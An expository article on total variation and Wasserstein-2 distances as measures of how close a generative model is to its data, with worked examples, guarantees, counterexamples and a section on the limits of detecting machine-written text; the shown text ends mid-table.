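# Total variation and Wasserstein-2 distance as measures of how close a generative model is to its data

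## What are total variation and Wasserstein-2 distance?

Total variation distance (TV) and Wasserstein-2 distance (W2) measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Machine learning researchers use them to measure how closely a generative model matches its training data. TV measures how much probability the two distributions place differently, while W2 measures how far that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The two distances can differ greatly for the same model, so it matters which one a researcher reports.

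### Why a generative model needs a distance

A generative model is a system, today nearly always a neural network, that produces new examples resembling existing ones, such as images, passages of text or recordings. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard set-up. Real examples come from an unknown probability distribution P, the data distribution, and the training set is a finite number of independent samples from it. Running the network draws a sample from its own distribution Q, the model distribution. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring Q near P, relying on the training samples because P itself is unknown.

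A classifier's error is easy to define. Each label it gives a photo is right or wrong, and the share of wrong labels on photos held back from training is a good estimate of its true error rate. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* that generative models have no agreed counterpart to this error rate. When a model is asked for a picture of a cat, there is no single correct picture to compare its output with.

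Judging samples one by one doesn't work either. If a model memorised a single superb cat photo and returned it every time, each sample would pass inspection, but the model would be a terrible description of what cats look like. The fault shows up only when we compare the whole of Q with the whole of P. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes the aim of generative modelling as producing samples similar to the training data, but calls this similarity "not necessarily well-defined". Choosing a distance between distributions defines it.

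There aren't many good ways to measure how close two distributions are in high dimensions. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) lists statistics built on kernel functions, optimal transport distances, the performance of a classifier that tries to separate real samples from generated ones, and divergences that compare the two probability densities point by point. W2 is an optimal transport distance. TV is usually grouped with the density comparisons, though it is also a transport distance.

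### Total variation distance

Start with events. An event is any set of possible outputs, such as "the image contains a cat" or "the top left pixel is black". P and Q each give it a probability. TV is the largest gap between those two probabilities over all events:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event (strictly a supremum). It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other.

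In a simple example, each image is a single pixel that is black, grey or white, with brightness 0, 1 or 2.

| | Black (0) | Grey (1) | White (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data distribution P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model distribution Q | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

P and Q differ most on the event "the pixel is not white", which has probability 0.8 under P and 0.6 under Q, so TV is 0.2.

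The second definition uses the densities p and q directly:

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

with a sum in place of the integral when the outputs are discrete. For the pixel, that is half of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.2 again. The two definitions agree because, as Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, note, the event with the largest gap is simply the set of points where p exceeds q. That set collects all of P's surplus over Q. Both distributions add up to 1, so Q's surplus elsewhere is exactly as large, and integrating the absolute difference counts the same discrepancy twice. Hence the half.

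Third, TV is one minus the overlap, where the overlap is the area under the lower of the two densities at each point. In the table, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, so TV is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The last definition uses couplings. A coupling of P and Q is a way of drawing x and y as a pair so that x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q. Drawing them independently is one coupling, and some others make x and y equal most of the time. TV is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that x and y differ. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (Madras and Sezer, 2010) gives all four definitions.

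The best coupling for the pixel draws a colour from the overlap with probability 0.8 and gives it to both x and y. Otherwise, it draws x from P's surplus (black or grey, equally likely) and makes y white. Then x and y have the right distributions and differ one time in five. No coupling does better, because x and y can't both be black more often than Q produces black, which is with probability 0.4, and the same reasoning limits each of the other colours.

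Some authors define total variation as twice this quantity, as Gibbs and Su (2002) warn in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*. Peyré (2025) uses a norm of this kind in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, so a value of 2 there corresponds to a TV of 1 here.

None of the four definitions uses a distance between outputs. Gibbs and Su list the requirement for TV as "any measurable space", which means any set of outcomes to which one can assign probabilities. TV therefore doesn't depend on whether grey is closer to white than black is.

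### Wasserstein-2 distance

For W2 it makes all the difference. W2 starts from a ground metric, meaning a distance between individual data points. The usual choice is the ordinary Euclidean distance ‖x − y‖ between two vectors. For images, that means comparing them pixel by pixel, or comparing vectors that a pretrained network computes from them, as the widely used Fréchet Inception Distance does. W2 is then the smallest root-mean-square distance between x and y over all couplings:

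W2(P, Q) = min over couplings of √( E ‖x − y‖² )

where E stands for the average over the pairs that the coupling produces.

Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, explain how to read a coupling as a transport plan, which gives the share of P's mass at each location x that goes to each location y. The transport problem goes back to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move a pile of earth into a pit of equal volume with the least effort. Leonid Kantorovich arrived at the modern version in the twentieth century while working on resource allocation.

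In the pixel example, moving mass by one shade has a cost of 1 per unit of mass, and moving it by two shades has a cost of 4. One plan keeps all the overlap in place and sends the surplus, 0.1 of black and 0.1 of grey, to white. Its cost is 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The best plan sends 0.1 from black to grey and 0.2 from grey to white, for a cost of 0.3. W2 is the square root of that, about 0.55. The best plan moves more mass, 0.3 instead of 0.2, but its cost is lower because it moves mass only one shade at a time and the cost grows with the square of the distance. On a line, the best plan always matches the distributions quantile by quantile, so the darkest tenth of P goes to the darkest tenth of Q, and so on.

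W2 is finite when both distributions have finite second moments, that is, when the average of ‖x‖² is finite under each. Images always meet this condition because their pixel values have a fixed range. The condition can fail for data with very heavy tails, and W2 may then be infinite.

TV and W2 are both metrics, meaning that they are symmetric, are zero only when P = Q, and obey the triangle inequality. Peyré proves the triangle inequality for W2 by gluing together a plan from P to Q and a plan from Q to a third distribution R, so that each unit of mass follows the first plan and then the second. Peyré also shows that, with the Euclidean ground metric, the square of W2 is the squared distance between the two means plus the squared W2 between the distributions after both are shifted to have mean zero. So if every image from a model is slightly too bright by the same amount, that shift counts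 in full toward W2.

Wasserstein distances also exist for exponents other than 2. W1 uses the average distance instead of the root-mean-square distance, and it is never larger than W2.

### One transport problem with two prices

The coupling definition of TV closely resembles the definition of W2. Peyré proves that TV is exactly the minimum transport cost if we replace the Euclidean ground metric with a crude one, in which the distance between x and y is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they aren't.

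Both distances are based on the smallest total penalty for turning P into Q, and they differ only in the penalty for moving mass. Under TV, the penalty is 1 per unit of mass, however far it moves. Under W2, it is the squared distance. That is why the best plans for the pixel were different. The best plan under TV moves as little mass as possible, while the best plan under W2 may move more mass over shorter distances.

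For example, let P be the normal distribution N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q be N(δ, 1), the same bell curve shifted right by δ.

For TV, the two densities cross at the midpoint δ/2, and P is the higher one everywhere to the left. The event with the largest gap is therefore "x is less than δ/2". Write Φ for the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) falls below a given value. The event has probability Φ(δ/2) under P and 1 − Φ(δ/2) under Q, which gives

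TV = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1.

*Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) derives the same formula by integrating the density difference on each side of the midpoint.

For W2, the plan that moves every point δ to the right has a root-mean-square distance of δ. No plan can have a smaller one, because the root-mean-square distance is always at least the gap between the means, which is also δ. So W2 = δ.

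| Shift δ | TV | W2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.9999994 | 10 |
| 100 | 1, to more than 500 decimal places | 100 |

For small shifts, the two distances grow in proportion to each other, with TV at roughly 0.4δ. By δ = 10 the curves barely overlap and TV is almost at its maximum, while W2 keeps growing with the shift. A model that is off by 100 therefore has almost the same TV as a model that is off by 10.

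The optimal plans for the two distances are also very different, even at δ = 1. The W2 plan moves every point, so it would score 1 under TV, the maximum, because TV counts how much mass moves regardless of distance. A TV-optimal plan leaves 62% of the mass in place and moves the other 38%. The mean still has to shift by 1, so the mass that moves has to travel about 2.6 on average. Any TV-optimal plan therefore has a root-mean-square distance of at least 1.6, compared with 1 for the W2 plan.

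### KL divergence and some vocabulary for data

A third quantity comes up constantly next to these two, mostly because it is easier to train on and easier to bound. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two densities, with the average taken over the data:

KL(P ‖ Q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

Minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over the network's parameters is the same as maximising the average log-probability that the model gives to real examples, which is the standard way to train many generative models. KL is not a metric, since swapping the two distributions can change its value. It also has no upper limit, and is infinite if the model gives probability zero to anything that has positive probability in the data, however rare.

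Pinsker's inequality connects KL to TV:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 )

A small KL therefore guarantees a small TV. For the two bell curves, KL is δ²/2, so the inequality gives TV ≤ δ/2. At δ = 1 the bound is 0.5, reasonably close to the true value of 0.38. At δ = 10 the bound is 5, which is uninformative because TV can't exceed 1. A small TV doesn't guarantee a small KL. If a model never generates a kind of image that makes up one in a million of the data, the TV can be one in a million while the KL is infinite.

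The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region that contains its mass. If the supports of P and Q don't overlap, TV is 1 however far apart they are, while W2 depends on the distance between them. In this field, a mode loosely means a cluster of similar data, such as all the handwritten sevens in a set of digits. Mode dropping means that a model hardly ever produces data from one of these clusters.

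Weak convergence is the usual mathematical notion of a sequence of distributions approaching a limit. A sequence converges weakly to P if the average of every bounded continuous function tends to its average under P. Panaretos and Zemel note that convergence in W2 is equivalent to weak convergence together with convergence of the second moments. Convergence in TV also implies weak convergence, but it doesn't guarantee that the moments converge. In general, neither TV convergence nor W2 convergence implies the other.

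The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension than the space used to record them. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) gives an example with dSprites, a collection of 64 × 64 greyscale images of a square, an ellipse and a heart. Each image is a list of 4,096 pixel values, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. But for any one shape, only its size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position vary, so the images of hearts lie on a four-dimensional surface in that space.

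Nobody knows the true number of dimensions of natural photographs, and the manifold hypothesis looks too simple for some data. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) cites evidence that token embeddings, the vectors large language models use to represent pieces of text, violate it. Li and Sarwate (2025) found that these embeddings look more like several manifolds joined together than a single one.

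## What does a small value of each distance guarantee?

Suppose a model's distribution Q lies within a small distance ε of the data distribution P. The probability of every event is then close under P and Q if the distance is total variation (TV), while many kinds of averages are close if it is Wasserstein-2 (W2). P could be the distribution of real daily temperatures, for instance, and Q the distribution of temperatures simulated by a weather model.

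### Events and bounded averages

If TV is at most 0.01 and frost occurs on 12% of real days, then frost occurs on 11% to 13% of simulated days. The real and simulated frequencies of every other event also differ by at most one percentage point, including events nobody thought to check, such as a temperature between 3.1 and 3.2 degrees.

If the TV between P and Q is at most ε, the average of any statistic that takes values between 0 and 1 differs by at most ε between them. To see why, suppose x is drawn from P and y from Q, coupled so that they are equal as often as possible. They differ with probability at most ε, and when they do, the statistic differs by at most 1, so its two averages differ by at most ε. Gibbs and Su list the largest such gap, in a rescaled form, as an equivalent definition of TV. For a statistic that ranges from a to b, the limit is (b − a)ε. If people rate single images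 from 1 to 5, a TV of 0.01 means that the average ratings of real and generated images differ by at most 0.04.

### How well a detector can do

TV also limits how well anyone can tell the two distributions apart. Flip a fair coin to decide whether to show a detector a real sample or a generated one. The detector answers "real" if the sample falls in some set A, and "generated" otherwise. Its probability of being right is

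½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A)).

The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is TV, so no detector, human or machine, can be right with probability above (1 + TV)/2, however much computing power it has. A detector reaches this limit by answering "real" wherever the density p exceeds q. With a TV of 0.01, the limit is 50.5%, half a percentage point better than guessing.

A detector that sees several independent samples from the same source can do better. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give the general rule. The formula stays the same, but TV now compares the distributions of whole batches of m samples. To bound that batch TV, draw m pairs independently from the best coupling. Each pair matches with probability at least 1 − ε, so all m match with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. Hence

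TV over m samples ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^m.

For ε = 0.01 and m = 100, the bound is 0.634, which allows an accuracy of about 82%.

How close a detector can get to this limit depends on the form the 1% difference takes. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, compares two pairs of coins that show the extremes. In the first pair, one coin lands heads one time in a hundred and the other never does. This is like a model that never produces an item that makes up 1% of the data. In the second pair, the coins land heads 50.5% and 49.5% of the time. Both pairs have a TV of 0.01 for a single flip, but the best detector's accuracy grows at very different rates:

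| Flips seen | Coins at 1% and 0% heads | Coins at 50.5% and 49.5% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 62% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 84% |

The first pair reaches the limit exactly. A single head proves that the source is the first coin, so the detector only has to wait for one. In the second pair, no single flip is conclusive, so the detector has to combine weak evidence from many flips.

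Avital and colleagues turn this into a general formula, accurate up to constant factors. They score each outcome as (p − q)/(p + q), which is 1 or −1 if only one of the distributions can produce it and near 0 if both produce it almost equally often. When a detector needs only a small edge over guessing, outcomes with large scores reduce the number of samples it needs much more than those with small scores do.

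The total variation distance between m independent samples from the model and m from the data is at least 1 − exp(−m·TV²/2), where TV is the distance for a single sample. Any nonzero TV therefore becomes detectable with enough samples. If TV is 0.01, the best test can tell whether a set of 60,000 samples came from the model or the data with at least 97% accuracy.

The many-sample bound matters when generated data replaces real data. If a researcher trains a classifier on m simulated examples instead of m real ones, the probability of any training outcome, such as the classifier failing a safety test, changes by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m. If the TV distance ε is 0.01, that is under 10 percentage points for ten examples. For a million examples, the bound is practically 1, so it gives no useful guarantee.

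### Processing the samples

Applying the same operation to real and generated samples can't increase TV. This is called the data processing inequality. Any event about the processed sample, such as "the blurred image looks like a cat", is also an event about the original, so its probabilities for real and generated samples differ by at most ε. If the operation is random, we can give x and y the same random numbers, and they will still match whenever they matched before.

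An invertible operation leaves TV unchanged, because undoing the operation can't increase TV either. Examples are converting the temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit and saving images in a different lossless format.

The inequality gives both upper and lower limits on TV. Many image generators produce a compressed code that a decoder then turns into a picture. The TV between the generated and real codes is an upper limit on the TV between the pictures, as long as the real pictures also come from decoding real codes. The TV between summaries of the samples is a lower limit on the TV between the samples themselves, so researchers can estimate such a limit from the accuracy of a trained classifier.

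### What Wasserstein-2 guarantees

Suppose W2 is at most ε. If we draw x and y from the optimal coupling, their root-mean-square distance is at most ε. This gives three guarantees.

- **Means.** The distance between the two means is at most the average distance between x and y, which is at most ε.
- **Root-mean-square norms.** The triangle inequality also holds for root-mean-square lengths, so √(E‖x‖²) and √(E‖y‖²) differ by at most ε. The same argument, applied after shifting both distributions to mean zero, shows that the standard deviations along any direction differ by at most ε.
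- **Lipschitz functions.** A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The averages of such a function under P and Q differ by at most Lε.

If the weather model has a W2 of 0.5 degrees, its mean temperature and standard deviation are each within 0.5 degrees of the true values. If a building's heating cost changes by at most £3 for each degree, the model's estimate of the average cost is off by at most £1.50.

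A small W1 is enough for the Lipschitz guarantee because, as Gibbs and Su note, W1 equals the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average under the model and its average under the data. A small W2 also guarantees that the model and the data have similar root-mean-square norms and standard deviations.

Panaretos and Zemel point out that Wasserstein distances are easy to bound from above, because any coupling gives an upper bound. For example, pairing each photo in a collection with its compressed version is a coupling, so W2 between the original and compressed collections is at most the root-mean-square compression error.

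Whether a W2 value is small depends on the units and the ground metric. The weather model's W2 is 0.5 in Celsius and 0.9 in Fahrenheit. If two 256 × 256 colour images differ by 1% of the range in each of their 196,608 values, the Euclidean distance between them is about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 1,130 on the equally common scale from 0 to 255. A distance between feature vectors can also rank two models differently from a distance between pixels. So a W2 value means little unless we know the ground metric and the typical distance between real samples.

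### What each guarantee leaves out

A small TV doesn't control the average of an unbounded quantity. Gibbs and Su give an example in which P puts all its mass at 0, while Q puts 1/n of its mass at n and the rest at 0. TV is 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, but the mean of Q is always 1. If Q puts that 1/n of its mass at n² instead, its mean grows without limit. A weather model with a TV of 0.001 could therefore be badly wrong about the average temperature if one simulated day in a thousand came out at a million degrees. A small TV does control the average when all outputs lie in a fixed range, as pixel values do.

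A small W2 doesn't guarantee that the model gives an event close to its real probability. If the real temperature is exactly 0 degrees every day and the model always gives 0.001, W2 is 0.001, but the event "at or below freezing" has probability 1 under the real data and 0 under the model.

W2 does control events if we allow some margin. Under the best coupling, x and y are more than r apart with probability at most ε²/r², by Markov's inequality. If x falls in A, then either y is within r of A or the pair is more than r apart. So

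P(A) ≤ Q(within r of A) + ε²/r².

If W2 is 0.5 degrees and the margin is 2 degrees, the real probability of frost is at most the model's probability of a day at 2 degrees or below, plus 0.0625. Gibbs and Su prove a similar result for W1, in which the margin and the error are both √W1.

### Conditioning on a rare event

Sometimes only a rare kind of sample matters. A bank that tests its reserves may want to simulate only days when the market crashes. Suppose S is the event of interest, with probability ρ under P, and we keep only the samples from each distribution that fall in S.

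If the TV between P and Q is ε, and at least one of them gives a set S probability ρ or more, then the TV between their conditional distributions on S is at most ε/ρ. To see this, suppose P(S) ≥ Q(S), so that P(S) ≥ ρ. The conditional densities on S are p/P(S) and q/Q(S). Since q/Q(S) ≥ q/P(S), wherever the first density is larger, it exceeds the second by at most (p − q)/P(S). Integrating this excess gives at most ε/P(S), which is at most ε/ρ. If Q(S) > P(S), the same argument works with P and Q swapped.

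Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, prove a slightly weaker version, with 3/(2ρ) in place of 1/ρ.

The error can grow by the full factor of 1/ρ. If crashes happen on 1% of days, a model could match P exactly on the other 99% and simulate only crashes of a kind that never occurs. Its TV from P would be 0.01 overall, but 1 after conditioning both distributions on a crash.

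Guo and colleagues then ask whether W2 gives a better guarantee. They study a diffusion model, a generator that learns to reverse a process which gradually adds noise to data. The simplest way to get only samples in S is to discard the others, but that takes about 1/ρ runs for each sample kept. Their method keeps the trained network unchanged and adds a correction to each denoising step to steer the sample towards S. The correction comes from h, the probability that a partly denoised sample would end up in S without steering. They estimate h with additional networks.

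Their TV bound for this sampler multiplies the original model's error by 3/(2ρ), but their W2 bound has no such factor. They conclude that W2 is the more suitable distance for generation under constraints.

The W2 bound requires much stronger assumptions, ten in all. The noised data must be strongly log-concave at every noise level, meaning that its density has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian. This rules out data with well-separated modes. The function h must also be strongly log-concave. The network's error in estimating the score (the gradient of the log-density of the noised data) must be small at every point, whereas the TV bound requires it to be small only on average.

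The factor 1/ρ is gone from the formula, but the constant in front still depends on how rare the event is. One of the ten assumptions requires the average of h^(−3/2) over the steered samples to stay below a constant K. The average of 1/h over those samples is exactly 1/ρ, so K must be at least ρ^(−3/2). The error bound in the proof grows with √K, which is at least about 32 for an event with a probability of 1%.

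A small W2 between two distributions does not, in general, guarantee a small W2 after conditioning on a rare event. Suppose the market falls by 10% on every real crash day and by 20% on every simulated one, and the model is otherwise perfect. If crashes make up 1% of days, W2 is at most 10 × √0.01 = 1 percentage point. Conditional on a crash, W2 is 10 points. Conditioning has therefore magnified the error by a factor of at least 1/√ρ, where ρ is the probability of a crash.

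Conditioning on an event S can greatly increase W2 if some of the mass lies near the edge of S. Let P put half its mass at 0 and half at 10, let Q put half at −0.001 and half at 10, and let S be the event "at least 0". W2 between P and Q is about 0.0007. Given S, P is unchanged but all of Q's mass is at 10, so W2 rises to about 7. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their general TV inequality for conditioning has no W2 counterpart. Their W2 result applies to a particular sampler and relies on how that sampler's errors evolve from step to step.

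### Detecting machine-written text

The best-known use of the detector argument is for text written by language models. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, bound the AUROC of any detector. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random machine-written passage a higher score than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Let TV be the distance between the distributions of human and machine passages. A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives

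AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the TV between machine-written and human-written text is 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. A university can catch 90% of machine-written essays while wrongly accusing at most 1% of honest students only if the TV is at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder because better models will have a smaller TV from human text. In a toy language of three-token sequences, where they could calculate TV exactly, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. For real text, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared web pages with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. But merging tokens into groups can't increase TV, so the TV between the grouped texts is only a lower limit on the TV between the original texts, which may not have fallen.

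More recent results are mixed. *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of human and machine text for testing detectors, reports that one detector did better on newer generators, though probably because its training data contained more text from models like them. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested language models as detectors. Averaged over all the detectors, accuracy was 72.8% on text from Claude Opus 4.7, the hardest generator to detect, and 80% on text from Llama 3.3 70B, the easiest. But the best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 99.2% across all the generators. On an evenly balanced test, that accuracy implies a TV of at least about 0.98, so the bound did not prevent accurate detection of the texts in that study.

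Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the bound is for a single passage. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can collect many posts, and the TV between sets of human and bot posts approaches 1 as the sets grow. If the TV for one passage is δ, roughly 1/δ² independent passages are enough for reliable detection. In one of their experiments, giving a simple word-count classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Dependent passages carry less information, so a detector needs more of them.

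This reply doesn't help a teacher who has only one essay from each student. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that students don't all write alike, so there is no single human distribution to compare with. A detector's false positive rate on each student's writing is at least its true positive rate minus the TV between that student's writing and the model's.

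In Garland's illustration, 10% of students each write essays whose distribution is within a TV of 0.05 of the model's. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of the honest essays by those students, which is 7.5% of all honest essays. If no student may face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays. Nobody has measured how many students write that much like a model, but Garland cites a 2023 study in which seven detectors misclassified 61.3% of English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers as machine-written.

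## How can one distance be small while the other is large?

A sequence of models can approach the data in TV while its W2 grows without limit, and another can approach the data in W2 while its TV never falls. Madras and Sezer give an example of each on the real line. In high dimensions, TV and W2 can give very different measures of closeness even for two Gaussians that differ by only 0.01 in each coordinate.

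### A little mass, very far away

In an example from the previous section, P puts all its mass at 0, while the model, now called Qₙ, outputs n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Su trace this example to a 1989 textbook by the mathematician Richard Dudley.

TV is 1/n, as before. Finding W2 usually takes a search for the best coupling, but here only one coupling exists. Since x is always 0, the pair is n apart with probability 1/n and 0 apart otherwise. Hence

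W1 = (1/n) × n = 1

W2 = √((1/n) × n²) = √n.

As n grows, TV tends to 0, W1 stays at 1 and W2 grows without limit. With n = 1,000,000, one output in a million is wrong on average, and W2 is 1,000.

TV can be small while W2 is large because TV does not depend on how far the misplaced mass is from where it should be. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives a general formula for two distributions on the same two points. If the points are a distance r apart and a share w of the mass is on the wrong one, then TV is w and W2 is r√w. With w fixed at any small positive value, we can make W2 as large as we like by increasing r. Carnegie Mellon's *Statistical OT Lecture 2* describes this case as moving a little mass away to infinity.

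Suppose all the data lie at one point and the model matches them except for a fraction w of its mass, which lies at a distance r. Then W2 is r√w and W1 is rw. The square root gives rare errors a lot of weight. If an error affects one output in 10,000, W2 is r/100, while W1 is r/10,000. If w = 1/n and r = √n, then TV is 1/n and W1 is 1/√n, so both tend to 0 as n grows, but W2 is always 1.

No such sequence exists if all outputs lie in a fixed range, because r then has a maximum.

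### Narrow bands in the density

Let P be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and let Qₙ have the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the same interval, which completes n full waves between 0 and 2. For example, P could be the distribution of average brightness in real photos, and Qₙ the distribution for a model that produces too many images in some narrow bands of brightness and too few in the bands between them. As n grows, the bands get narrower, but the density still ranges from 0 to 2.

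TV is half the average of |sin(2πnx)|. The average of |sin| over any whole number of waves is 2/π, so

TV = 1/π ≈ 0.318 for every n.

The event whose probability differs most between P and Qₙ is that the output falls in a favoured band, which has probability 0.5 under P and 0.818 under Qₙ. A detector given the band locations correctly identifies the source 65.9% of the time from one sample and over 99% of the time from 100 samples, however narrow the bands are.

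For W2, we can write down the best plan exactly. The best plan on a line matches quantiles, and under the uniform distribution the cumulative probability at any point is the point itself. The best map from Qₙ to P is therefore simply the cumulative distribution function of Qₙ:

T(x) = x + (1 − cos(2πnx)) / (2πn).

Every point moves to the right, by at most 1/(πn). To get W2, we average the squared movement over Qₙ:

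W2² = 1/(4π²n²) × ∫₀¹ (1 − cos(2πnx))² (1 + sin(2πnx)) dx.

Over each wave, (1 − cos)² averages 3/2, and its product with the sine averages 0. The integral is therefore 3/2, which gives

W2 = √(3/8) / (πn) ≈ 0.195/n.

So W2 tends to 0 while TV stays at 0.318. A cruder plan shows why. It leaves the overlap in place and moves the surplus in each favoured band half a wave to the right, into the neglected band next to it. This moves 31.8% of the mass, the least any plan can move, but only by 1/(2n). Rearrangements over short distances add little to W2, even when they involve a lot of mass.

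Rémi Peyre (2011), not the Peyré cited earlier, proves a general version of this in *Comparison between W2 distance and Ḣ⁻¹ norm, and localisation of Wasserstein distance*. W2 is at most twice the largest gap between a function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over all functions whose root-mean-square slope under P is at most 1. A function with a limited slope can't rise and fall much within a narrow band, so fine ripples in the density produce only a small gap. For the bands above, the largest gap is √(3/8)/(πn), which equals W2, so the bound is too large by a factor of two.

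Low-order moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) also miss fine detail. The Carnegie Mellon notes give a bound which implies that if two distributions on the interval from −1 to 1 have the same first k moments, the W1 distance between them is at most a constant divided by k. TV has no such bound. A distribution on ten well-chosen points can match the first 19 moments of the uniform distribution, yet the TV between them is 1.

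Seismologists use this insensitivity when they reconstruct underground structures from noisy recordings, by adjusting a simulation until its waves match the recorded ones. *Optimal Transport for Seismic Full Waveform Inversion* (2016) shows that W2 is much less sensitive to noise than the usual pointwise comparison of the two signals. But *The quadratic Wasserstein metric for inverse data matching* (Engquist, Ren and Yang, 2019) finds that the smoothing that makes W2 less sensitive to noise also reduces the resolution of the reconstruction at a given noise level. The insensitivity is therefore a disadvantage when the fine detail is real.

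### What convergence means in each distance

The table compares the two examples as n grows.

| n | Far-away mass: TV | Far-away mass: W2 | Narrow bands: TV | Narrow bands: W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.318 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.318 | 0.0019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.318 | 0.000019 |

A sequence of models converges to P in TV if the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and P assign to the same event tends to 0. The convergence must be uniform over events, so at each n a single bound must hold for every event, including events chosen for that n.

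For any event that doesn't depend on n, the probability under Qₙ tends to the probability under the data as n grows. For example, the probability that the output is between 0.2 and 0.3 tends to 0.1, because the surpluses and deficits inside that interval nearly cancel once the bands are much narrower than it. But for each n there is a different event, that the output falls in a band where Qₙ has a surplus, whose probability is 0.318 higher under Qₙ than under the data.

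Convergence in W2 means weak convergence (of the averages of bounded continuous functions) together with convergence of the second moments. Peyré proves that we can replace the condition on second moments with one on the tails:

sup over n of E[ ‖y‖² ; ‖y‖ > R ] → 0 as R → ∞,

where y comes from Qₙ and the average counts only outputs farther than R from the origin. In other words, outputs beyond a large enough radius must contribute almost nothing to the second moment of any model in the sequence.

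The models with far-away mass converge weakly, since an event with probability 1/n has little effect on the average of a bounded function. But they fail the tail condition, because for any radius R, every model with n > R has a stray point beyond R that contributes (1/n) × n² = n to the second moment. The models with narrow bands meet the tail condition because all their outputs lie between 0 and 1. They also converge weakly, because a continuous function is nearly constant across a narrow wave, so the surplus and deficit nearly cancel in the function's average.

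The central limit theorem gives a more familiar example. The number of heads in n fair coin tosses, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, has a distribution that converges weakly to the standard normal. Its second moment is 1 for every n, so W2 also tends to 0. Gibbs and Su point out that TV is nevertheless 1 for every n. The rescaled count takes only n + 1 values, and a normal variable has probability zero of equaling any of them. For the same reason, TV is 1 between any finite set of samples and a continuous distribution.

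Exact matches are also hard to achieve in the simulations that Madras and Sezer study. To show that a Markov chain (a process in which each step depends only on the current state) is close to its long-run distribution, researchers often run two copies with shared randomness. In a continuous space, it may be easier to bring the copies very close together, which is enough for a Wasserstein bound, than to make them land on exactly the same point, as a TV bound requires.

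### Tiny shifts in many dimensions

Both examples so far are on a line and need a sequence of models. In high dimensions, one ordinary-looking model is enough.

A 256 × 256 colour image has d = 196,608 values. Let P be the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, so each value of an image is independent N(0, 1) noise. The model Q produces the same noise with 0.01 added to every value.

W2 is the length of the shift, 0.01 × √d ≈ 4.4. A typical sample has a norm of about √d ≈ 443, so the optimal transport plan moves it by about 1% of its norm.

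To find TV, rotate the axes so that one of them points along the shift. A standard Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, so P and Q now agree on every axis except that one, where they are two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 4.43 apart. The formula for two shifted bell curves gives

TV = 2Φ(4.43/2) − 1 ≈ 0.97.

The best detector adds up the values in a single image and is right 98.7% of the time. Under P, the total has mean 0 and standard deviation √d ≈ 443. Under Q, its mean is 0.01 × d ≈ 1,966. The detector classifies the image as the model's when the total is above 983. A detector that uses only one of the values is right just 50.2% of the time. Adding up the values helps because the shifts all point the same way, so their total grows in proportion to d, while the random variation partly cancels and grows only as √d.

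| Size of image | Number of values | TV | W2 | Typical norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 1 |
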